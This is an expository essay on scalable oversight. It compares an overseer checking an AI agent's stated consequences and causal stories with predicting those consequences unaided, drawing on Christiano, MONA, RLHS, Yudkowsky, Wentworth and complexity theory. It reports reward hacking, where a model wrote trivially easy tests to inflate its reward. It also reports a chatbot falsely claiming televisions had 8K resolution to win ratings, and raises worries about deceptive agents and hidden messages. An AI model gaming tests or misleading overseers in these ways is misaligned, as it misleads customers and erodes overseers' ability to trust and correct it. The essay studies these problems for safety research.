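# Checking a stated consequence versus predicting it unaided

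## Why an overseer may need to be told what an action will do

To predict an action's consequences unaided, a person works out its effects from the action alone. To check a stated consequence, they start from a claim that the action will have a certain effect and find out whether the claim is true. The distinction matters in AI safety because AI systems now propose code, research and plans that their overseers could not have produced, and the overseers still have to decide which proposals to accept.

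The agent is the AI system that proposes an action and predicts what it will do. The overseer is whoever judges the proposal, whether a person, a team, or a group with its own AI tools. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers proposes to change one setting. An engineer who sees only the new setting has to work out everything it affects. If the engineer also reads that the nightly backup fails because it runs out of memory at two in the morning, and that the change will prevent this, they can check the memory log for the shortage.

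### Scores that rest on a forecast

Overseers judge actions during training as well as afterwards. In training by evaluation, the agent proposes an action, the overseer scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning and the score a reward. In a board game, a few lines of code can check who won and assign the reward, but no such code exists for most of what people want from an assistant, so the overseer has to use judgment.

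Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, considered how to train an agent when the effects that matter are far in the future. An overseer who cares only about human happiness may still want the agent to help with basic science, because the science may one day improve cancer treatment. A reward equal to human happiness would teach the agent to do so in principle, but the algorithm would have to wait for the happiness to arrive, and nobody can train an agent with a 40-year delay. Christiano saw only one real way out, which is to base the score on what the overseer expects to happen. The overseer then has to predict the consequences and judge how good they would be. It helps if the overseer carries out the action first and watches its early effects, but the overseer must still predict the later ones.

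An overseer often needs a more precise forecast than people can make. Christiano gives the example of a cup of coffee for Alice. The overseer could estimate how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then subtract. Suppose the two estimates have independent errors of about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the coffee really adds a tenth of a point. The difference is then off by about 14 points (10 times the square root of 2), and the overseer would have to average about 20,000 such pairs to shrink the typical error to the size of the effect. Comparing the two actions directly is better, because most of the uncertainty about Alice's year is the same either way and cancels. But a direct comparison requires some idea of how the two years would differ.

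Scoring by forecast also limits what an agent learns to do, because the agent gets no reward for a good effect that the overseer fails to foresee. Christiano conceded that this ties the learner's competence to that of whoever sets the reward, and said it was unclear what other options there were.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this idea and were frank about the cost. An ordinary reinforcement learner picks the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards. Under MONA the future rewards drop out of the sum and the overseer's forecast takes their place:

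reward = *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The approval must not depend on what later happens. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind stated the hypothesis behind such schemes, which is that the overseer will approve plans that lead to good outcomes for reasons the overseer understands.

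MONA throws away evidence about results because an agent can learn to interfere with that evidence. In one of the MONA experiments, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model came to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

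AlphaGo, a Go program, played Move 37 in the second game of the match in which it beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer who scored moves by personal forecast would have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with their method. Giving up such moves would be pointless in Go, because the rules determine who won. Elsewhere, a baffling action may be a discovery or a bad action that the scoring rule happens to reward, and the overseer cannot count on being able to tell which. Letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it gives the agent another way to please the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues write that such explanations are compatible with their method, though they can make it more likely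 that the agent gets a high score with a single bad action.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how badly this can go. It used a simulated shop in which a chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer had to ask about them. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another from ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. A larger language model gave the ratings during training. Then 200 people tried the trained chatbots, half with each version. The table gives their averages.

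| | Learned from immediate ratings | Learned from ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew whether the product met their needs | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could hardly tell the two apart when they judged them. In a sample conversation from the same project, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer who required 8K resolution that two televisions had it, when neither did. The customer had a stated claim to go on but no way to test it before paying.

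The two groups draw opposite lessons about training. Liang and colleagues want raters to see simulated outcomes, so that the agent gains nothing by making those outcomes sound better than they are. Farquhar and colleagues reply that rewarding outcomes lets agents set up multi-step exploits, and they would rather keep the forecast and fix its faults in other ways. The shop results are good evidence that unaided human forecasts make a poor target for training, at least where the agent is also the main source of information. They don't show how much better the forecasts would have been if customers could have inspected the products first.

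### When the agent knows more about its action than the overseer

Christiano uses the name "informed oversight" for the problem of scoring an action correctly when the agent knows something about it that the overseer does not. In his example, an overseer asks an agent for an original painting and receives a striking one. It may be a close copy of a work the overseer has never seen, and the overseer can't tell by looking at it, because originality depends on where the picture came from. If the agent consulted a library of images as it worked, the overseer can check which ones, but if the copied work is stored in the agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behavior), the overseer would need new techniques to find it.

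Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, gives reasons to doubt that being more intelligent than the agent is enough for an overseer to judge its actions well. Training works as intended only if the agent can't predict where the overseer's score differs from an action's real value. Otherwise, the agent will learn to choose actions that the overseer scores too highly. A less intelligent agent can still predict these errors if it had a thought while choosing its action that the overseer never had.

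A Sudoku grid with few enough starting numbers has many solutions. An agent finds one and shows the overseer only part of it. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution, and so cannot tell whether the agent's part belongs to any complete solution. If the agent hands over the rest of the grid, the overseer can easily check the rows, columns and boxes.

Another of Arbital's examples is hard to fix that way. The overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, but cannot tell whether a picture contains one. As a commenter on the entry pointed out, there can be a short proof that a picture is bad, which shows the message and how to decode it, but there is no short proof that a picture is good. Similarly, when an agent claims that an action will have a certain effect and explains how, it can often back up the claim with something the overseer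 can inspect. It usually can't do that for a claim that the action will have no other effects. Confirming a stated effect therefore leaves open whether the action has further harmful effects that nobody has stated.

### Whether people can check what they could not have found

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the gap in knowledge defeats human checking altogether. Three entries in his long list of "lethalities", the reasons he expects such AI to kill everyone, make up the argument:

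1. A powerful AI searches parts of the space of options that people do not search. They cannot foresee all its options, nor see all the consequences of its outputs by their own mental effort.
2. Its outputs pass through a huge world, known to people only in part, before they have their real consequences.
3. A plan that people could not have made themselves works because the AI has figured out something they don't know. At the very least it knows that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want.

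Yudkowsky argues that people cannot inspect an AI's output and determine whether its consequences will be good. He adds that if a person could fully understand an AI's plans in some field before it carried them out, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that field. He is thinking mainly of one enormous task, stopping anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he concludes that no plan for it could be both powerful enough to work and simple enough for people to check.

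This argument is hard to fault as an account of unaided prediction. Someone who lacks the fact that makes a plan work will not derive the result from the plan, just as a thirteenth-century reader could not have worked out from drawings of an air conditioner that the air would come out cold. But the conclusion is about checking, so it needs the further premise that the AI cannot, or will not, pass on the missing fact in a form that people can test. Sometimes it can. If the AI names a catalyst that a chemist would never have thought of, the chemist can still run the reaction. Yudkowsky would answer, as he does in his list, that a claim from the AI is one more output, which a deceptive system would choose for its effect on the reader. That is a serious worry, but it concerns honesty and the quality of the test, and it does not follow from the size of the search or from ignorance of the world.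 The argument also requires knowledge of *all* the consequences, which is far more than anyone needs to find out whether one stated effect will occur.

Christiano's reply, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, was that Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. It fits badly with experience of research and development, he wrote, where verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain. A reader asked for examples from different fields, and he supplied several:

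- A mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with one. In machine learning a judge needs more than a typical paper provides, such as the code or an independent replication.
- It is easier to verify that someone has written good software than to write it, given the chance to use the program, clear explanations of what the author did and why, and good tests.
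- Seeing that general relativity or quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena is much easier than inventing either theory.
- Confirming that a graphics chip or a quantum computer works is far easier than building one. Christiano called this completely clear if the judge can run experiments on the machine, and almost certain, though he had less firsthand experience, if the judge has only the design and the manufacturing process.

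In Christiano's examples, the judge has more to go on than the bare output. The software comes with explanations and tests, the paper with code or a replication, and the chip with a bench to run it on. Yudkowsky says people cannot foresee an output's effects just by looking at it, but none of these judges has to. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. Christiano's cases show that judging is easy when the producer supplies the right material, or when the judge can try the thing and see what happens. An overseer cannot test an action this way if it can be taken only once and its effects come late.

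Other readers objected that Christiano's examples come from cooperative settings. They said checking may be harder than doing the work oneself when someone is trying to deceive, as in espionage or fraud. Christiano answered that a person who tries as hard as possible to make something that *looks* like useful AI hardware will typically end up making useful AI hardware, since faking it is much harder. He thought that even with a deliberate fake, recognizing a sound argument that the hardware is useless would be much easier than building the fake.

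*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the worry about AI agents that do alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), without assuming that the agents intend to deceive. Training pushes such agents toward results that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that survive will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Many will not resemble the mistakes that human researchers make, and some of the agents' arguments may be too difficult for humans to evaluate. If that is right, experience with refereeing papers is a weaker guide than Christiano's list suggests, because referees learned to review by finding human errors.

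### Knowing which questions to ask

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the reply on different grounds in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). If he picked a random item in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he expects he would usually find a flaw he had never noticed, one that made his life worse and that would have been worth the extra cost to avoid. Buyers miss such flaws because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects that when people hand alignment work to AI, the results will likewise have important flaws that aren't obvious, and the people who ordered the work won't know where to look. He gives "approximately-zero probability" to Christiano's being right on this point, though he still allows a real chance that handing over the work succeeds.

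This rests on a general claim about expertise, that in many fields most of the difficulty lies in working out which questions to ask. Easily checked answers are little help to a judge who doesn't know what to ask. In an example from the discussion under Wentworth's post, a contractor delivers a large block of code, and the client wants to know that it does the job and has no security holes. Tools can prove such things about a program, but the client must first write down exactly what the program should do, which can take as much work as writing the program. Checking can also be hard for purely mathematical reasons, as with deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. Several people added that an author can stick to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever arrives.

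Defenders of Christiano's view had a fair answer to part of this. They had claimed that checking is *easier* than producing, while Wentworth was arguing that checking is not *easy*. A refrigerator with hidden flaws is evidence against their claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would take less effort than finding the flaws, and nobody believes that. But this answer only partly helps an overseer, because checking can be far easier than producing and still be infeasible, as it would be if a human team needed a thousand years to produce a plan and fifty years to check it.

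Some of Wentworth's cases are also about something other than prediction. In one, a buyer wants the refrigerator that best serves their own long-term values, which they cannot write down. No claim about what a refrigerator will do, however well supported, would settle which one to choose. The rest of the objection appears in an earlier exchange about the saying that people who aren't computer hackers can't tell who the good hackers are. Someone replied that a novice can still check whether a particular hack works, with much less effort than inventing it would take. The response was that a good hacker also cares about other things, such as whether anyone else will be able to read the code or change it later, and a novice won't think to ask about them.

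A novice can answer a question once someone has asked it, but can't be relied on to think of it. If an agent states the effect of its action, the overseer can check whether the action will have that effect. If the agent also explains the steps that lead to the effect, the overseer can check each step. But the agent has then chosen which questions the overseer considers. How does requiring the agent to state an action's effect, and how that effect comes about, change the effort and reliability of oversight?

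## What a causal story adds to a bare prediction

How hard the overseer's job is depends on what comes with the proposed action. There are four possible tasks:

1. Predict from the action alone. The overseer doesn't know which of its effects will turn out to matter.
2. Judge a bare claim. The agent adds a stated consequence, so the overseer has a yes-or-no question to answer.
3. Judge a claim that comes with a causal story. The agent also sets out the steps from the action to the effect. Each step is a link, and the overseer can examine it on its own.
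4. Run the action and look.

### An air conditioner in the Middle Ages

Yudkowsky's medieval reader can attempt all four. The reader has correct drawings of an air conditioner but still can't see why the air would come out cold. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes this predicament. It calls an agent strongly uncontainable, relative to an observer, if the agent knows facts the observer doesn't and can use them to form strategies the observer would not recognize in advance as successful.

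Chess produces a milder kind of unpredictability. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well by making those moves. But a spectator knows all the rules Deep Blue plays by and lacks only its ability to search through positions, whereas the medieval reader could search for a lifetime and still lack the fact that makes the machine work. Arbital notes that even an AI that is less competent than people overall can surprise them if it searches a part of the space of options that they find hard to handle.

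A reader with only the blueprint sees a closed loop of tube, a pump, a narrow valve and two coils with fans, one inside the house and one outside. They can predict a breeze and some noise. If they had to guess about temperature, they might say the room will get warmer, since machinery warms up as it works.

Now someone tells the reader that the machine cools the room. The reader checks the drawing for ways of cooling a house that they understand, such as shade, a draft, or cold river water running over a nearby surface, and finds none. A careful reader would probably reject the claim, even though it is true. A bare claim is a great help to someone who has the relevant facts and had not put them together, but someone who lacks a crucial fact can do little except ask how far to trust the speaker.

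A causal story about an air conditioner adds the steps by which it cools a room. The pump squeezes a vapor, which makes it hotter than the air outdoors. The vapor gives up heat in the outdoor coil and turns to liquid. The liquid passes through a valve into the low-pressure half of the loop, where it boils and becomes very cold. Room air loses heat as it blows over the cold indoor coil.

So far the reader has only more assertions from the same stranger, and no more reason to believe that squeezing a vapor heats it than to believe that the machine cools. But they can easily test the new assertion with a fire piston, which is a tube, closed at one end, with a tight greased plunger. Driving the plunger in hard heats the air inside enough to light tinder. A medieval woodturner could have made one. To test the claim about the boiling liquid, the reader can dab strong spirit on one hand and water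 on the other. The spirit feels colder as it dries, because a liquid takes up heat when it turns to vapor. If the only way to test the relation between pressure and temperature were to build the whole air conditioner, the story would not make the stranger's claim any easier to check.

This reader understands the electric motor no better than the cold air. But the cooling only requires something to turn the pump, so the storyteller can replace the motor with a waterwheel, which the reader understands. Similarly, an overseer can ask an agent for a causal story made of links the overseer can test.

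A reader with a working air conditioner in the room can check that it blows cold air by holding a hand in front of it, without knowing any physics. But they learn only about that room on that day. If they test it in April, they won't know whether it will work in August until then, unless they know the causal story. The outdoor coil has to stay hotter than the outdoor air or heat won't leave it, so they can check whether the coil will get hotter than the air in August.

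Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner to make a point about human minds, which people understand poorly. He expects a superintelligence to have ways of defeating its human operators that they would not understand even if they saw the plan. Simple experiments are harder to find for minds than for air conditioners, since testing a supposed law of persuasion means trying it on somebody. By contrast, chemists know the laws of ordinary chemistry well enough to reject some claims outright, such as a recipe for turning lead into gold with common reagents, however clever the person or machine that proposes it.

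### What the overseer has to check

Many proposals that matter are less tidy than a machine. Suppose an agent proposes that a city charge drivers to enter its center. It states that the charge will cut the city's hospital admissions for asthma by 5% within ten years, which means 100 fewer a year in a city that now has 2,000. Its causal story has four links. The charge leads people to make fewer car trips, fewer trips produce less exhaust, less exhaust leaves the air cleaner, and cleaner air means fewer asthma attacks bad enough for a hospital. (The city and all its figures are invented.)

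This stated consequence combines three claims: a causal path runs from the charge to the admissions, no defeater blocks that path, and the effect is as large as the agent says. A defeater is a fact missing from the causal story that would stop or reverse the effect.

To check that the path exists, the overseer can use evidence from anywhere a link has operated, even if no single city has gone through the whole sequence. Traffic counts from cities that already charge drivers can help test the first link, and readings from air monitors beside a road closed for repairs can help test the next two. Causal stories are attractive in large part because an effect nobody has observed may consist of links that people have observed many times.

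The links have to be causal, however. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, a history of how philosophers have tried to define explanation, Wesley Salmon discusses some well-known problem cases. A sharp drop in a barometer's reading is a good basis for forecasting a storm, but the same atmospheric conditions cause both, and pushing the needle down would not start a storm. Similarly, districts with few cars might have little asthma because their residents are rich.

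In another of the traps, someone casts a dissolving spell on table salt, which then dissolves in water. An overseer who tested the link "salt under this spell dissolves" would see the salt dissolve every time. The test is informative only if the overseer also tries salt without the spell. Similarly, testing the road charge means comparing traffic with and without it, since trips might have fallen anyway if, say, a new metro line had opened the same year.

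Defeaters are harder to check for. If an entire air conditioner sits inside a closed room, every link in its causal story still holds. The vapor heats up, the liquid boils, and cold air blows off the coil. But the room gets warmer, because the hot coil and the pump are in it too. In the city, drivers may avoid the charge by taking the ring road, past the housing estates where most of the children with asthma live. The bus company may meet the extra demand with its oldest diesels, or the next mayor may abolish the charge in its third year.

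An overseer who checks only the four links will miss all of this. They can ask the agent which defeaters it considered and why it dismissed them, and check those answers, but they can't tell from the list whether it is complete. Ruling out defeaters is harder than supporting a link, because the overseer has to show that none occurs anywhere in the city over ten years, rather than find some good examples of the link at work.

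The size of the effect is a matter of measurement and arithmetic. Suppose the agent's figures are that the charge will remove 20% of car trips, that traffic causes half of the pollution people breathe, and that admissions fall by half a percent for every 1% fall in pollution. If exhaust falls in proportion to trips, then:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05

That is the 5% the agent stated. Now suppose the true figures are 15% of trips, 40% of pollution, and a fall of 0.3% in admissions for each 1% of pollution:

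0.15 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.018

The charge then prevents 36 admissions a year instead of 100. A reviewer might have let any one of those errors pass, but together they remove almost two-thirds of the benefit, even though the path is real and nothing blocks it. The fire piston is limited as evidence in the same way, because it confirms that compression heats air but doesn't show whether a unit of a certain size could cool a cathedral. Even a correct figure for one path is not the net effect, which is the total change in admissions across every path from the charge, including paths that cancel or amplify each other.

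### How much work the story saves

A simple model captures the trade-off. Suppose that without any claim from the agent the overseer can think of *N* paths by which the action might affect the outcome, and needs *c* hours to work through each. Unaided prediction then takes up to *N* × *c* hours. If the agent supplies a causal story of *k* links, the overseer spends *v* hours on each link and *d* hours looking for defeaters. The verification advantage is the amount of work this saves at the same reliability:

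verification advantage = *Nc* − (*kv* + *d*)

In the earlier example, the engineer's agent wants to change one server setting so that the nightly backup stops failing. Suppose 200 programs read the setting and each takes half an hour to examine. The agent's story has four links, each of which the engineer can check against the logs in an hour. To look for defeaters, the engineer makes the change on a copy of the server and runs the night's jobs there, which takes six hours.

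Suppose an analyst can think of 60 paths by which the road charge could affect asthma admissions, and each takes 10 hours to investigate. The agent's causal story follows one of these paths, and each of its four links takes 5 hours to check. But the analyst has no copy of the city to experiment on, and any of the other 59 paths might contain a fact that cancels the effect, so the analyst still has to work through them all.

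| | Server setting | Road charge |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided prediction (*N* × *c*) | 200 × 0.5 = 100 hours | 60 × 10 = 600 hours |
| Checking the links (*k* × *v*) | 4 × 1 = 4 hours | 4 × 5 = 20 hours |
| Looking for defeaters (*d*) | 6 hours | 59 × 10 = 590 hours |
| Total with the story | 10 hours | 610 hours |
| Verification advantage | 90 hours | −10 hours |

The causal story cuts the engineer's work to a tenth. The analyst would have done slightly better to ignore the story, even though checking its links took a thirtieth of the work of exploring the 60 paths. Someone who explores every path finds the defeaters along the way, so unaided prediction already includes the search for them. A causal story saves work by letting the overseer skip the other paths. If a defeater could be on any of those paths, the overseer has to explore them after all, and *d* grows until it cancels the saving.

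The analyst could stop after spending 50 hours on defeaters. That would cut the total to 70 hours, but the answer would be less reliable, to a degree that depends on how often a wrong story passes such a check. A better option is to shorten the search itself. If the city tried the charge on one bridge for a few months, it would soon find out about the detour along the ring road, though it would learn nothing about the next mayor.

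These figures make unaided prediction look easier than it is, because the model assumes that the right path is among the *N* that the overseer can think of. The medieval reader wouldn't think of it, and could spend the full *N* × *c* hours on drafts and river water without reaching the right answer. The story gives them that path, and the fire piston only adds to the time needed to check one link. The model also understates the difficulty of both methods by treating the paths as separate. In a real city they interact, and there are far more combinations of paths than paths. The model is most accurate for formal puzzles such as Sudoku, where the rules settle everything that could be wrong with an answer and *d* is zero. Computer scientists have long studied how much easier checking is than solving for problems like these.

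### Explaining what has already happened

People are used to judging causal stories about the past, in accident reports, diagnoses and history books, and may judge forecasts by the same standard. An influential theory of explanation would support this. The philosopher Carl Hempel, in work that included a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and the particular circumstances. On this view, an explanation and a prediction are the same argument and differ only in whether the event has happened yet, so any story good enough to explain an effect would have been good enough to forecast it if the same information had been available beforehand.

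Michael Scriven's best-known counterexample, from 1959, is paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain. It develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated through all its earlier stages, so when a patient has paresis, doctors can say that untreated syphilis is the reason. Yet by the figure that Salmon gives, only about 25% of people with latent untreated syphilis go on to develop it. A doctor who predicted paresis for 100 such people would be wrong about 75 times, and the correct forecast for any one of them is that it won't happen. The two directions have very different probabilities:

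P(syphilis | paresis) = 1

P(paresis | untreated syphilis) ≈ 0.25

A defender of Hempel can reply that syphilis is only part of the explanation, just as buying a ticket is only part of why somebody won the lottery. *Causes and Explanations* includes the missing part in a small model. One variable records whether the patient has syphilis. Another, *U*₂, represents a "disposition to paresis", meaning whatever else decides whether a person with syphilis develops the disease. Someone who knows this model and learns that a patient has paresis can infer both that the patient has syphilis and that *U*₂ = 1. A doctor who examined the same patient years earlier would have known about the syphilis but could not have found out the value of *U*₂.

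The outcome is evidence about the causes. In another of Scriven's examples, a bridge collapsed from metal fatigue. Investigators who have ruled out an excessive load and outside damage can conclude from the collapse that the fatigue was severe enough to cause it. An inspector who found the same fatigue a week earlier would have needed other evidence to judge its severity.

Salmon thought the paresis case does not refute the strict form of Hempel's thesis, which covers only explanations whose laws and circumstances logically guarantee the event. He found it "quite telling" against the broader form, which also covers explanations that make an event merely probable. Claims about what a policy or a medicine will do are nearly always probabilistic.

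Salmon's 1971 theory further weakened the link between explanation and prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the theory holds that we explain an event by giving the factors statistically relevant to it, with the correct probabilities, however low. Suppose a patient with a streptococcus infection takes penicillin and has a 20% chance of a quick recovery. The same facts then explain the quick recovery if it happens and the lack of one if it doesn't. Salmon accepted this result, though he acknowledged that many people would find it unintuitive. Even if the theory works for explanation, an overseer can't accept a forecast on those terms, because a story that fits both outcomes equally well gives no reason to approve an action for the sake of one of them.

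In some sciences, explanations can work well even if they would have made poor forecasts. Cleland, in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, argues that researchers who study particular past events often accept a hypothesis without a successful prediction, and rarely reject one because a prediction failed. Their predictions are typically too vague to test a hypothesis decisively.

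Suppose the city introduces its road charge, and ten years later asthma admissions have fallen by 100 a year. An analyst who wants to know whether the charge was responsible can check for most defeaters in records, which show whether the ring road filled with traffic, which buses the company bought and whether the mayor kept the charge. The analyst must also rule out rival causes, such as a better inhaler introduced in the same years. The overseer judging the proposal today has the same four links but none of those records, so should be less confident in the story than the analyst will be, even if the story is true.

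For the same reason, an agent that correctly explains past changes in admissions has not yet shown that it can forecast them. The overseer could test this by giving it other cities' records up to the day each one introduced a charge, asking what happened next, and comparing its answers with the results. The test is valid only if the agent did not see those results in training.

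## When checking a stated effect takes less computation than working it out

Computer scientists judge how hard a task is by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input. A task takes polynomial time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube, and computers can usually handle such tasks. Trying every combination usually takes exponential time, so a few extra items can put the task beyond any computer. By this measure, checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding one. For some yes-or-no questions, though, only one of the two answers is easy to prove.

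### Short proofs and short refutations

Suppose someone at Facebook has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow uses this example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, and notes that nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying every group of 300. In a network of a billion people, the number of such groups has more than 2,000 digits. But checking a given list of 300 names takes only 44,850 lookups, one for each pair.

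Three classes of yes-or-no questions describe the situation:

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which every true "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a group of 300 mutual friends?" belongs here, because the list of names is the proof. (Formally, the size of the group is part of the question.)
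- co-NP contains the questions for which every true "no" has such a proof. "Does every group of 300 include two people who aren't friends?" belongs here. One list of 300 mutual friends refutes the claim, but nobody knows a short way to prove it when it is true.

The claims in a forecast divide in a similar way. The claim that a causal path exists resembles a question in NP, because one path proves it. One defeater refutes the claim that nothing blocks the path, so that claim resembles a question in co-NP. This is only an analogy, since no one can give a computer a complete list of facts about a city.

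The hardest problems in NP are called "NP-complete", which means a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding groups of mutual friends is one of tens of thousands of NP-complete problems. A problem is "NP-hard" if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and "co-NP-complete" if it is among the hardest in co-NP.

Nobody has proved that the NP-complete problems lack fast methods. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but the question has been open since 1971 (Maier, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, 2026). If P and NP were equal, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long (Fortnow, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic settled an algebraic version of the question in November 2026 by proving that certain polynomials need more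 than polynomially many additions and multiplications (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle P versus NP itself soon. The hardness results below assume that P and NP are different.

### Programs that halt

Wentworth thinks that people who say "verification is easier than generation" infer too much from P and NP. Their intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check, so it supports the claim only for problems of that kind.

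His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Such a program is easy to write, since one that prints a word and ends will do. But verifying that a given program halts is impossible in general, because no method works for every program.

Christiano replied that almost any task has borderline cases that are hard to judge. For example, anyone asked to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the person judging it can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and stops only if it finds one.

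Other people in the discussion thought the example was unfair because the author of the program hadn't supplied a proof. It may be impossible to decide whether an arbitrary program has some property, but it is easy to check a formal proof that it does. Similarly, someone can make a number with one multiplication of two large primes. A reader would have to factor the number to confirm how it was made, which can be infeasible, unless they are also given the two primes, in which case they can multiply them and test that each is prime.

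Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when there is an adversary, because the checker then has to be right about every possible input. Asking the adversary to try again gives it another chance to fool the checker. He argued that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If the penalty for missing one were death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. He added that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

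Christiano pointed out that if the penalty for making an error were death, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He agreed about the software, and said the difficulty arises because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But once somebody points to the flaw, a correct claim that the code is insecure is usually quick to confirm. He asked for an example of a security flaw that is hard to confirm.

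Wentworth responded that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He suggested that juries are unreliable partly because ordinary jurors can't recognize a flaw in one lawyer's argument even after another lawyer exposes it. Christiano replied that researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten, or a hundred hours to confirm. He had looked at entries in a contest for programs that hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. As a last resort, a person who claims to have found a security flaw can prove it by breaking in.

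Being able to send a proposal back helps an overseer a lot in judging a stated effect. If an agent's causal story has an untestable link, the agent can look for another story or another action. But sending proposals back doesn't help with defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the story, if the overseer doesn't know about them. Christiano's answer depends on someone else finding the defeater, which is one reason to have a second AI argue against the first. It also depends on being able to settle whether the defeater is real once someone has named it. A hacker can show that a server is insecure by breaking into it, but a critic who says that the next mayor will abolish the road charge can't demonstrate that in advance.

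### A robot with two errands

An overseer is usually given a plan rather than writing one, and must either work out its effects or check that it has the effect its author states. *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* (Nebel and Bäckström, 1994) compares these two tasks and comes closest to a theorem about the difference between unaided prediction and checking.

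In the model, the world is a list of conditions, each true or false. If an event's preconditions are all true, the event makes some conditions true and others false. Otherwise it does nothing. The events are partly ordered, which means that some must come before others but the rest of the order is unknown.

Temporal projection is the task of computing the consequences of such a set of events. For a condition *p* and an event *e*, it asks one of two questions:

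- Possible: is there *some* allowed order in which *p* is true just after *e*?
- Necessary: is *p* true just after *e* in *every* allowed order?

Nebel and Bäckström illustrate this with a robot called Robby, which starts in a hall with coins for the phone and an almost empty battery. One errand is to enter room A, call its master from the public phone there, and return to the hall. The other is to enter room B, recharge at the electric outlet there, and return. The steps within each errand happen in the order given, but nobody knows how the two errands are interleaved.

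Suppose the robot enters room A and the next event is the move from the hall to room B. The robot isn't in the hall, so nothing happens. The call then succeeds, but the recharging event does nothing because the robot isn't near the outlet. After the remaining events, the robot is back in the hall, its master has received the call, and the battery is still almost empty.

There are 20 ways to interleave the errands. Both errands succeed in only two orders, where the robot finishes one before it starts the other. In nine orders only the call succeeds, and in the other nine only the recharging does. A successful call is therefore a possible consequence but not a necessary one. In the model, recharging a full battery damages it, but that can't happen in any of the 20 orders because the battery starts almost empty and the robot recharges at most once.

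A person can list 20 orders by hand, but ten errands of three steps each would give about 4 × 10²⁴, so projection by listing soon becomes infeasible. This leaves open whether a cleverer method could avoid the list.

Dean and Boddy, who had defined the problem, showed that no fast method exists for most versions of it, but conjectured that there was one for the simplest. In that version, exactly one condition is true at the start, and every event needs one condition, makes it false and makes one other condition true. This is like a traveler moving between ports on ferries that each sail once. Suppose the ferries are V to W, V to X, W to X, W to Y, X to Y, and Y to Z. The traveler starts at V and always boards the next ferry to leave from wherever they are. The timetable is unknown, except that the ferry from X to Y leaves before the one from V to X, and the ferry from W to Y leaves before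 the one from V to W. Could the traveler end up at Z?

Anyone who sails straight from V to X has missed the boat from X to Y and is stuck. Anyone who sails to W has missed the direct boat from W to Y, but can still go by way of X. So the answer is yes, and the only route is V, W, X, Y, Z. Each fact about the timetable rules out using a particular pair of ferries together. Deciding whether a route exists that uses at most one ferry from each forbidden pair is NP-complete, and Nebel and Bäckström showed that any case of this problem can be turned into a timetable like this one. Even the simplest version of the "possible" question is therefore NP-complete, and the "necessary" question is co-NP-complete.

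Someone who wants to get a traveler to Z can find any route on the map and run those ferries in order, which takes polynomial time. Under these restrictions, making a plan is much easier than predicting what an arbitrary set of events will do. Nebel and Bäckström suggest this may be because a planner would never create the kind of tangled timetable that makes prediction hard, even though it could.

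### Checking a plan one precondition at a time

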